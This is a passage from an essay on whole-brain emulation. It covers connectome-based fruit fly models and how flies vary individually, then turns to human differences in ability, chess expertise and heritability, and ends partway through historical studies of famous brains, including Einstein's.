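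One of the correct predictions was new. Researchers had thought that a little-understood class of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved the same way.

The donor died when its brain was mapped, so the living flies were all different animals. The 91% therefore measures how well one female's wiring represents feeding and grooming in fruit flies generally. A high score would be expected if these reflexes are nearly the same in every fly, and it gives no reason to think that the model resembles its donor more than it resembles other flies.

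### A body for the fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected the model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% accuracy in its behaviour. The 2024 paper reported the same score from tests of a model brain without a body.

In a video, Eon Systems' virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. The company's more technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that every 15 milliseconds the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in the right sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves the body accordingly.

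The body comes from an earlier project called NeuroMechFly. The engineers took the walking controllers from the same project, which imitate the gait of real flies, and modified them slightly. The brain model only steers these controllers. A pair of neuron types sets the direction, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects movement. A real fly, by contrast, has more than a thousand neurons running from the brain to the body. The engineers also added a model of the fly's visual system, but they describe its effect as "decorative" because it hardly changes what the simulated fly does.

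It is unclear how much the walking depends on the fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington, who connected a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly body walked. Srinivas Turaga, a research group leader at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Outsiders had trouble checking this because, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for the link to the body. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

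This criticism means that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful copy, because the more capable the controllers that engineers attach, the less the result depends on whose brain supplied the wiring. It does not apply to the 2024 model, which had no trained parts and mostly stopped working when its connection strengths were shuffled.

### Flies that play video games

The newest fruit fly map comes from a male. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals*, announced it for Google on 3 September 2026, the day the scientific paper appeared. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which the female map lacks. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the male map has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synapses. Comparing it with a female connectome, the researchers found 262 cell types that exist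 in only one sex and another 114 that exist in both but are wired differently. Any model of the male would therefore inherit features of its sex.

Within days programmers had connected the map to video games. *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard, describes simulated flies that parallel-park a car, solve a Rubik's Cube and dance to the Village People. The software engineer Alex Wormuth built one that plays the shooting game Doom. Its software converts the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for more than 4,000 light-sensing neurons, then converts the resulting brain activity into turns, steps and shots.

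In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concludes that most of the demonstrations with published code do not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and could not play others, because it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had put a very flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by training. Mineault thinks the demonstrations are fun and might lead to real research, but that the connectome is irrelevant in such cases.

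The following table separates what three of these models take from their donor from what they take from elsewhere.

| Model | From the scanned fly | From other flies or earlier studies | Chosen or trained by the builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues' brain | Wiring, synapse counts, and images used to guess each neuron's chemical | Voltages, delays and decay times | The effect of one synapse |
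| Eon Systems' fly with a body | The same female's wiring | A body based on an X-ray scan of a fly, a model of motion vision, the known roles of a few output neurons | Walking controllers, and the links from senses to brain and from brain to movement |
| Wormuth's Doom fly | The male's wiring | The known role of certain dopamine neurons in punishment | The links from screen to brain and from brain to game controls, and a rule for learning |

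Everything in the middle column and most of the last column would be the same whichever fly the builders scanned. If the scan is the only part of a model that can differ between donors, the next question is how much the scans differ.

### How alike are two flies?

Schlegel and colleagues compared the FlyWire female with the hemibrain, an earlier connectome that covers part of another fly's brain, to see whether the new map represents the species or just one unusual fly. On the whole, it represents the species. Nearly every neuron in the hemibrain had a match of similar shape in the new map, and most cell types looked much the same in both flies.

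However, about a third of the cell types proposed from the hemibrain did not reliably turn up in the second brain. Schlegel and colleagues therefore redefined a cell type as a group of cells that are each more like cells in another brain than like any other cell in their own. This definition is based on what flies share, so it is nearly the reverse of the roadmap's test for an individual emulation, which is based on whatever makes a copy more like its donor than like anyone else.

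*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presented the map, concludes that the wiring of one brain should be useful for studying any normal fruit fly, because strong connections mostly agree between the two flies. A large exception is the mushroom body, which a fly needs to learn and remember smells. Its main neurons vary a great deal between the two brains, and some of its connections look almost random. A fly's brain is therefore most individual in the part it uses for learning, but the variation is not necessarily a record of what each fly had learned. Much of it may be chance, as it seems to be in the worms.

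*Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* (2025) describes oddities found among more than 6,000 fly brains, including one in which a memory-centre neuron that normally occurs once on each side occurred twice on one side. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* (2023) reports a more common variation: about 5% of ordinary flies lack the usual difference between left and right in one central circuit. Markovitsch, Mitić and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential formation of Drosophila circuit asymmetry via prolonged structural plasticity*, note that animals with less asymmetric brains often do worse on cognitive tasks. If that holds for these flies, a builder who scanned one at random would have about a one in twenty chance of picking a poor donor, and would not know it without comparing the map with others.

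### Could anyone recognise the fly?

Level 5 of the roadmap asks for a copy that someone who knew the donor could recognise. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, found a trait that would make this possible even in a fly. When they gave freely walking flies an object to head for, some walked straight towards it and others wandered. A fly that wandered on one occasion tended to wander on the next, although its genes were nearly identical to those of a fly that walked straight.

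The difference came from a small group of visual neurons, the dorsal cluster neurons, whose wiring varies by chance during development. The more the wiring differed between a fly's left and right sides, the better the fly kept to its course. To test whether the wiring was the cause, Linneweber and colleagues silenced these neurons, and a fly's anatomy no longer predicted its behaviour. When they made the wiring more asymmetric, flies oriented better.

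This difference in ability between individuals is visible in their wiring but does not come from their genes. The best fly's offspring or clones would be no better than average, so anyone who wanted a copy with its sense of direction would have to scan that particular fly. Averaging many flies might even produce a worse model. If the wiring is heavier on the left in some flies and on the right in others, the average would be symmetrical, and a model built from it would steer worse than most of the flies.

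A level 5 test for flies would be to film a fly walking between two objects, scan its brain, run the model and see whether the model wanders as much as the donor did. The existing models could not pass, even though the synapse counts presumably reflect the asymmetry in the scanned brain. Eon's fly hardly uses its vision to choose where to go, and its walking controllers imitate flies in general, so they would hide a donor's style of walking.

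A simpler test, which needs no body, would be to run the same equations on the connectomes of two flies, stimulate the same neurons in both, and compare the results. Shiu and colleagues compared one female's wiring with shuffled versions of itself, which shows that wiring matters, but not that it matters which fly the wiring came from. If a second female gave the same results, the model would have inherited only what the species shares. If the results differed, one would still have to rule out tracing errors and check that the difference was larger than the effect of the model's own assumptions. Changing the one tuned constant by 30%, for example, altered between 5% and 10% of the predictions. The feeding reflex would probably come out much the same in both flies, because the model depends on strong connections, and those mostly agree between flies.

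### Wiring that cannot learn

Even if a model passed such a test, it might be unable to learn anything. In Shiu's equations, $v$ and $g$ change from moment to moment, but the connection strengths $w$ never do. Sensory input therefore affects only $v$ and $g$, and its effects fade within a fraction of a second unless a loop of neurons keeps itself active. If the model received sugar after the same smell a thousand times, it would respond to the smell the last time exactly as it did the first, whereas a real fly would learn to expect food. Andregg says that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories because its neuron model has no rules for plasticity.

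Such a model is hard to place among the roadmap's levels. It contains one animal's wiring in detail, including its chance peculiarities, but it can't learn, which nearly every fly can do. So it has part of what an individual emulation (level 5) needs without meeting the standard for a species-generic one (level 4). This fits John Fiala's view that the brain's chemistry needs a finer model than its wiring does.

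The reason is that a connectome records where the synapses are at one moment, whereas learning depends on how they change. A rule for changing them might look like

$$\frac{dw_{ji}}{dt}=\text{(something that depends on the activity of } j \text{ and } i \text{ and on local chemistry)}$$

and a still image does not reveal what belongs inside the brackets. The builders have to find that out from living animals and add it.

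Wormuth tried to make a simulated fly learn from playing DOOM. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, when the game character takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, a part of the brain that real flies use to learn to avoid things. But Wormuth says there is no proof that the fly survives longer as a result, and an earlier version failed tests for conditioning, the simple learning that links a signal to a reward or punishment. By mid-September the fly had killed an enemy, though Wormuth doubted that it had learned to.

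It is also doubtful whether the scan captures what the donor had learned. The roadmap's check with a trained animal might fail on a fly, because flies learn about smells largely by weakening certain synapses, and a weakened synapse can still be visible under the microscope and be counted. Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength, so a connection that training had weakened without removing any synapses would be as strong in the model as it was before training. Mineault lists the exact strength of a synapse among the things that a connectome leaves out. But Witvliet and colleagues found that in worms the number of synapses is a fair guide to their size, which gives some hope of capturing memories that last long enough to change the anatomy.

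The missing plasticity could count for or against the donor objection. If the builders have to supply the learning rule from general knowledge of the species, every copy gets the same rule, and any differences in how well the donors' own rules worked would disappear. A slow learner's copy could then learn as well as a quick learner's, apart from any effect of wiring. But if donors differ mainly in their wiring, the shared rule would leave those differences in place.

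Flies are probably a poor guide to which of these is true of people. Mineault points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their wiring drives most of their behavior, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. A human scan would have to preserve far more detail specific to the individual than a fly scan does, and a human emulation would lose far more without plasticity.

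### Moods, hormones and the will to work

Besides plasticity, a connectome leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a copy made from wiring alone might therefore lack a person's moods and motives, and that this could ruin it as a source of useful intelligence. He notes that neuromodulators can switch whole circuits on or off, and that in the worm they affect every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections, so the connections alone cannot determine which of these states a brain is in.

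If so, an energetic donor might have a listless copy. Mandelbaum thinks the consequences for ability could be severe, since a copy that wanted nothing would not act on its own, however much it knew. Running a billion such copies to solve a problem would not help, because none would have a reason to start. Such a copy might not even think, because on many philosophical accounts a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action.

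Mandelbaum's argument is about moods and drives. Mandelbaum does not argue that memories lie outside the wiring, so a copy could in principle keep everything its donor knew and still not act on it.

The fly models support part of this. Two failures of Shiu's model involved neurons that it oversimplifies. One of them, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. Eon acknowledges that hunger, fullness, arousal and mating state are largely missing too. A real fly extends its proboscis for sugar when it is hungry, but the model reacts to sugar the same way however much it has eaten.

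One reply is that few people who work on emulation propose to copy wiring alone, and most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured more detailed models. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply and calls the position functionalism below the level of the neuron. On this view, what matters to the mind is still what the parts do, but the parts are smaller than neurons. Mandelbaum objects that this removes the main attraction of emulation, which was that builders could copy a mind without first having to understand so much. If they had to go down to individual molecules, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

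That worry depends on how much detail the builders would have to include, and there are many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a list of every molecule. A model that tracked the concentrations of a few dozen modulators in each region, and the receptors on each type of cell, would need much more data than Shiu's. But the builders could add these facts about parts and local rules without knowing how a brain produces a plan or a desire. Nobody has yet shown that this would be enough, even in a fly.

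Modelling brain chemicals and their receptors would also change what a copy takes from its donor. Receptors and their effects are largely the same across the species, so the builders could supply them from general knowledge, as Shiu and colleagues did with the threshold at which a neuron fires. The amount of each chemical varies from person to person and from hour to hour, so the builders would have to choose a level. They could try to match the donor on a typical day or choose a more alert setting, much as doctors prescribe hormone tablets to people whose thyroid produces too little. A donor's drive would then be easier to adjust in the copy than a skill that depends on millions of particular connections.

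## How far apart human donors would be

Psychologists have measured differences between people for more than a century, and accurate copies would differ in the same ways. Three imagined donors can serve as examples: an adult of average ability, a chess master, and a mathematician of the rank of John von Neumann (1903–1957), who gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis, helped found game theory, and described a design that most computers still follow. The comparison assumes that each copy is faithful, can learn, and has its donor's will to work.

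On the first day, all three copies can hold a conversation, read a newspaper and follow instructions. One can also beat nearly anyone at chess, and another can follow proofs that very few people understand. These gaps are huge and undisputed. The copies' abilities after a year of study are harder to predict, because they depend on how much of each gap is specific skill and how much is general capacity.

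### What a test score measures

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later tests show the same pattern. Scores for vocabulary, mental arithmetic, shape puzzles and quick copying of symbols all correlate positively, and psychologists summarise this with a single number per person, the general factor or $g$. In the simplest model, someone's standardised score on test $k$ is

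$$x_k=\lambda_k\,g+s_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $s_k$ is everything particular to that test, including luck on the day. If the $s$ terms are unrelated, two tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, so two tests that each have a $\lambda$ of 0.7 correlate at 0.49. In a broad set of tests, $g$ typically accounts for a little under half of the variation.

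The general factor, $g$, describes a pattern in test scores, which does not prove that one thing in the brain causes it. Individual tests also measure abilities that $g$ leaves out. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* estimates how much of the variation in each test common genetic variants account for, before and after removing $g$. Removing $g$ reduced the share from 22% to 6% for a test of fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on prior knowledge), but did not reduce it for a test of the sounds that make up words. A donor with a high $g$ could therefore be ordinary at some things.

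An IQ score ranks a person's performance on a set of tests against other people's. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone with 115 did better than about 84% of people. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a person with 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70. A score is also weak evidence of whether someone knows how to wire a house or finishes what they start. Scores around 160 are nearly useless, because only about one person in 30,000 should score that high and test makers have hardly anyone there to compare. In any case, the surviving evidence of von Neumann's ability is his work and his colleagues' stories.

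Short tests can also be unreliable. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave many of its volunteers a reasoning test of 13 or 14 questions. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from two sittings correlate at only about 0.6, and that the test correlates at about 0.55 with general ability as measured by longer tests. Anyone who picked donors using such a test would often pick the wrong ones.

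### Genes, twins and copies

People often turn to heritability to decide whether differences in ability are deep or superficial. In its usual narrow sense, heritability is

$$h^2=\frac{V_A}{V_P}$$

where $V_P$ is the variance of a trait in some population and $V_A$ is the part of it that comes from the added-up effects of genetic variants. It describes differences within a population, and it does not divide one person's ability into a genetic part and a learned part. If a country gave all its children equally good schools, the heritability of test scores would probably rise, because one source of difference would have shrunk, although nobody's genes had changed.

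The classic method compares twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers estimate $h^2$ by doubling the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins correlated at 0.8 and fraternal twins at 0.5, $h^2$ would be 0.6. Van den Berg and colleagues report that twin and sibling studies give estimates of about 0.6 to 0.8 for general intelligence. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* gives estimates by age, about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood.

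Newer methods use DNA directly. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in UK Biobank. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* illustrates the idea with two neighbours, one sharing 50.001% of your genes and the other 49.999%. With enough pairs of strangers, researchers can check whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar traits. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of fluid reasoning test scores at 0.33, and at 0.41 when they compared relatives instead.

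The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies overstate heritability about twofold, because relatives share surroundings as well as genes. He notes that the DNA estimates for education and reasoning fell from 48–61% to 32–34% after corrections for ancestry and birthplace, while the estimate for height hardly changed. He doubts that even the last correction removed all the bias. By contrast, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) uses sibling comparisons to argue that genetic prediction of cognitive ability reflects direct effects of a person's own genes.

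Part of the gap may come from the short test, because random error in a score adds to $V_P$ and so lowers $h^2$. Dividing 0.33 by the reliability of 0.6 gives about 0.55 for whatever the test measures consistently, which is not far below the twin estimates. But this correction also scales up any remaining bias, so it does not establish how much of the gap comes from the short test.

The dispute over heritability matters much less for emulation than it would for cloning. A clone of von Neumann would share only his genes, so predicting its ability would require knowing how much they contributed to his. A copy of his brain would have the effects of his genes, his tutors in Budapest and his luck, so it would start out equally able whether the heritability were 0.3 or 0.8.

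A highly heritable trait can still change when surroundings do, so heritability doesn't determine what a year of study could do either. *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* cites evidence that the intellectual climate at home and extra years of education both affect IQ. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated the gain at one to five IQ points per additional year of schooling, though it is unclear how much of that is general capacity and how much is practice at the kinds of questions found on tests.

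### What workers get done

Test scores rank people but don't measure how much more work one person gets done than another. In 1990 the industrial psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch pooled measurements of output from workers in the same job. They expressed the standard deviation as a percentage of the average worker's output, and found that it grew with the complexity of the job. The last two columns here are calculated from their percentages, assuming that output has a bell-shaped distribution.

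| Job | Standard deviation of output | Worker one deviation above average, compared with one deviation below | Average of the top 1%, compared with an average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Medium complexity | 32% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Complex | 48% | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |

An employer who wanted copies to do routine filing would gain rather little by searching for a superb filing clerk, but the choice of donor would matter a good deal more for a lawyer or an engineer. The figures cover only people who already had the job, so an average adult might do worse in a complex job than the table suggests. They also reflect experience and effort as well as capacity.

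The spread in research is wider still. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities at once, such as spotting a good problem, working on it, knowing when to stop and writing it up, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight such abilities would produce $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as much. A tenfold difference in output therefore doesn't require a brain ten times as good, because being a third better at each ability is enough.

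If Shockley was right, small differences in capacity between donors could produce very large differences in what their copies achieve. But some of the factors he described may be learned, and a copy could learn them too. We cannot tell from output figures which factors are learned.

### The master and the shuffled board

Chess is the best place to separate them, because it has both an exact measure of skill and a long series of experiments. Players have Elo ratings, and the expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a point, is

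$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A chess master is rated about 2200 and a beginner about 800, so the beginner should score about one point in three thousand games against the master. If this gap reflected general capacity, chess masters would be a different kind of thinker from everyone else.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found, contrary to his expectations, that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, using positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games. On the first try, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

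They then placed the same pieces on the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory was no larger than anyone else's. It held perhaps five items, but for a master each item was a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces. Researchers usually estimate that masters learn about 50,000 chunks over years of play and study.

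That result came from only one master, tested on only two random middle-game positions, and later work corrected it. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) collected 55 experiments from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. In 49 of them, experts remembered random material better than novices did. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies. Sala and Gobet argue that a shuffled board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and that experts notice more of them because they know more patterns. But a slightly better memory could produce the same small advantage.

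Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled earlier studies and found that chess skill correlates at about 0.24 with cognitive ability, including short-term memory. That corresponds to about 6% of the variation in skill. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults. These figures probably understate the role of capacity, because people who find the game too hard tend to quit and so are missing from the samples. Even so, most of the differences between players seem to come from practice and other causes.

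Much of a player's knowledge applies only to some parts of chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes experiments in which players who specialised in certain openings did about one standard deviation better on positions from those openings than on others. Grandmasters played like masters in positions outside their speciality. So the master's copy would lose a little of its strength if a different first move led to an opening it didn't specialise in.

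### After a year of study

If the master's copy enrolled in law school, the evidence suggests that its chess training would give it no advantage. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, such as algebra helping with geometry, from far transfer, such as algebra helping with Chinese. They combined meta-analyses covering 21,968 people who had trained with chess, music, video games or memory exercises. The training produced near transfer. The initial estimate of far transfer was about 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero when they counted only studies whose control group also did some engaging activity and corrected for unpublished results.

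Only three studies of chess had such a control group, all with children, so the conclusion is tentative for chess. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 chess players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found one significant difference, when chance would produce one or two. Chess masters do seem to be more intelligent than the average person (Sala and Gobet, 2017, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*), but probably because intelligent people are more likely to become masters. The copy would therefore bring that moderate advantage to law school, but its 50,000 chunks would not help it there.

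A year of study would not let the average adult's copy catch up much in chess. In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked Argentine players how long they had practised. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, ranging from about 3,000 to about 23,600. A year of full-time study is roughly 2,000 hours. Languages take less time to learn. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows roughly 600 to 750 hours of classes for Portuguese and about 2,200 for Mandarin. Its students are a selected group, but after a year an ordinary copy could probably speak decent Portuguese and would probably still struggle with Mandarin.

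The mathematician's copy is the hardest to judge. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who did exceptionally well on a mathematics test by about the age of thirteen. Even within the top 1%, the higher scorers later earned more doctorates and patents and published more, so there seems to be no level above which extra ability stops mattering. The children had had little time to learn advanced mathematics, which suggests that the test partly measured capacity.

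Von Neumann's life comes close to the experiment. He heard about the ENIAC, an electronic computer under construction in Philadelphia, in the summer of 1944. By the end of June 1945 he had written the report on its successor that led to the standard computer design being named after him. He drew heavily on ideas from the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, and he already knew a great deal of logic. An average adult given the same year and the same colleagues would almost certainly not have written the report, but it is much less clear how one who had also had von Neumann's previous thirty years would have done.

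### A small gap on a long line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, thinks people greatly exaggerate differences in human intelligence. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence as a line with a mouse at the left, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Einstein almost on top of each other, with a long stretch of line to their right. He puts the two humans so close because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, with at most small genetic adjustments between them, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two people apart. Hofstadter, whose dialogue imagines Einstein's brain copied into a book, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

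The genetic evidence fits the claim about design. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, studies link intelligence to thousands of variants, each of which typically accounts for 0.01% to 0.02% of the variation. That looks like many slight adjustments to one design. It is less clear that distance between designs is the same as distance in intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper from 2026, questions whether intelligences can be put in a single order, as Yudkowsky's line requires. If Shockley's multiplication is right, brains very close in design can differ tenfold in what they produce.

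On Yudkowsky's view, the donor objection is true but minor. Choosing Einstein instead of the village idiot would move an emulation only slightly along the scale of intelligence. This agrees with Chalmers's argument that a better donor cannot take anyone past the human range. But an employer or research institute choosing between emulations would be comparing them with one another, so a comparison with a far superior machine wouldn't help.

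### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to infer similar performance from similar brains. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely crawl because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Someone who builds a car that barely crawls shouldn't conclude that it will soon be as fast as the rest, because the slow rocket cars already contain nearly all the design work of the fast ones and the new car may not. In the same way, the most intelligent humans may simply be "better instantiations of the same design". Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living person's.

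Grace also explains why people would vary in ability whatever the brain's design. Each generation adds harmful mutations and natural selection removes them, so a population always carries some. If many of these affect the brain, some people will always think less well than others. Recent genetic studies partly support this. Van den Berg and colleagues report that in certain genes, rare variants that cut a protein short lower test scores by a quarter to a whole standard deviation, or 4 to 15 IQ points. Wainschtein and colleagues attribute about 43% of the heritability of educational attainment to rare variants and the rest to common variants, which are not obviously harmful.

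AI Impacts gives more evidence that the human range is wide. Besides Shockley's laboratories, it cites a Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the contestants scored zero and one scored 100. It also notes that chess programs took about forty years to improve from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this with Go, where programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a champion within six months.

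But chess is a poor example here, given what the memory experiments found. The 2,000-point gap between a beginner and a world champion comes mostly from study, and the beginner's brain might be as good as the champion's. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of such gaps comes from underlying ability and how much from learning. Chess programs did have to close the gap, but part of it was a difference in knowledge of chess.

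Grace's rocket cars still strengthen the donor objection. She was writing about how hard it is to design a better mind, but emulation copies a mind without designing one. Builders who copy a car without understanding it also copy its broken fuel tank. If people differ in capacity mainly because of faults, the choice of donor matters until somebody learns to find those faults and repair them in the copy. The repairs might then be quick.

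### Can everyone understand everything?

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, takes a third view, that the only difference between people that matters is what they know. He argues that a brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory, so its hardware is limited only by speed and storage, and technology can extend both. He attributes all other differences to the software, meaning ideas, skills and wants. In Naval's *Deutsch Files II* he applies this even to aliens, whose computers could be faster and have more memory, "but that's it".

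In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on this. Patel said that in a national survey, more than a fifth of American adults had literacy too low to total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, barring brain damage, because a problem that affects so many people must lie in their software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and to his own relatives, who emigrated and quickly learned languages they had never planned to speak.

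The 1992 survey gives Deutsch some support. A quarter of the people in the lowest group were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English, and 62% of the group had not finished school. Patel then asked why the IQs of identical twins raised apart are so similar, with a correlation he put at 0.8. Deutsch replied that adoptive parents might unknowingly treat the twins alike because of some trait they share. Patel fairly objected that this relies on a trait nobody has identified. Gusev's criticism of twin studies helps Deutsch more, but even the DNA-based estimates of heritability are well above zero, and Deutsch would have to explain all of them by how people are treated or by inborn software that they can replace.

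The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* casts doubt on the first step of Deutsch's argument. A child in kindergarten could learn the simple operations that make up any computation and have no idea what they were for. The same is true of the man working the valves in Searle's pipes. Being able to execute any program guarantees little, because a brain must also find or absorb the right one.

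If Deutsch is right, the donor objection concerns only particular skills and attitudes, and every healthy donor's copy could in principle catch up with the mathematician's. The data cannot refute this directly, because his claim sets no limit on how long catching up would take. The slowest of the Argentine masters needed about eight times as many hours as the quickest, but he still became a master. Most people don't have eight times as many hours, but a copy might, because a computer could run it eight times as fast. Running it faster would not let it hold more in mind at once, though, so a proof whose parts it had to see together might stay out of reach until its builders enlarged its working memory or it learned, like the chess master, to see ten pieces as two groups.

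## Whether ability can be read from a human brain

If some donors have more capacity than others, the difference should be somewhere in the brains that technicians scan. Anatomists have looked for it in the preserved brains of famous people since the 1850s, and neuroscientists now look for it in scans of thousands of living volunteers. If builders knew where it was, they could pick a donor from a scan, and might even give one donor's advantages to another donor's copy.

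### From a washerwoman to Lenin

After the great mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss died in Göttingen in 1855, his friend Rudolf Wagner, an anatomist there, persuaded Gauss's son to let him keep the brain for research. Within seven years Wagner had published two studies that drew on measurements of 964 brains. The mathematics lecturer Brian Burrell says in Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain* that neither a brain's weight nor its folds corresponded to its owner's intellect. Gauss and a washerwoman both had brains with intricate grooves, and the naturalist Georges Cuvier and a manual labourer both had huge brains.

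In the 1920s researchers began to look for signs of ability in the brain's cells rather than on its surface. After Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet government invited the German neurologist Oskar Vogt to study his brain, and Vogt's laboratory cut it into about 31,000 slices. In 1929 Vogt reported unusually large pyramidal cells in the third layer of the cortex. Cells in this layer send many of their fibres to other parts of the cortex, so Vogt inferred that Lenin had been exceptionally good at connecting ideas. Critics replied that people with severe intellectual disabilities can have such cells too. Strokes had also badly damaged the brain, and the government Vogt was working for wanted evidence of genius. The Moscow institute that grew out of this work collected the brains of many more eminent people and kept outsiders away from them. Its anatomists did not publish a description of Lenin's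 brain until the 1990s, and they reported nothing sensational.

### Three studies of Einstein's brain

Albert Einstein, whose brain Hofstadter imagined as a book, died in Princeton in 1955 at 76. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist on call, removed the brain within hours and got permission from Einstein's son only afterwards. Harvey photographed and measured it, then had a technician cut much of it into 240 blocks. The hospital fired him in 1960 for refusing to give up the brain, and he took it to the Midwest, where he kept it in a beer cooler.

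The first study to attract wide attention came thirty years after Einstein's death. Marian Diamond and colleagues at Berkeley asked Harvey for four blocks, counted the neurons and the glial cells that support them, and compared the results with those from 11 other men. In one of the four blocks, from the left parietal lobe towards the back of the brain, Einstein had significantly more glial cells per neuron. Diamond had earlier found that rodents in stimulating cages develop more glial cells per neuron, so she thought the surplus resulted from heavy use. Newspapers reported it as the cause of Einstein's genius. If Diamond was right, a scan of Einstein's brain when he was twenty might have shown nothing unusual.

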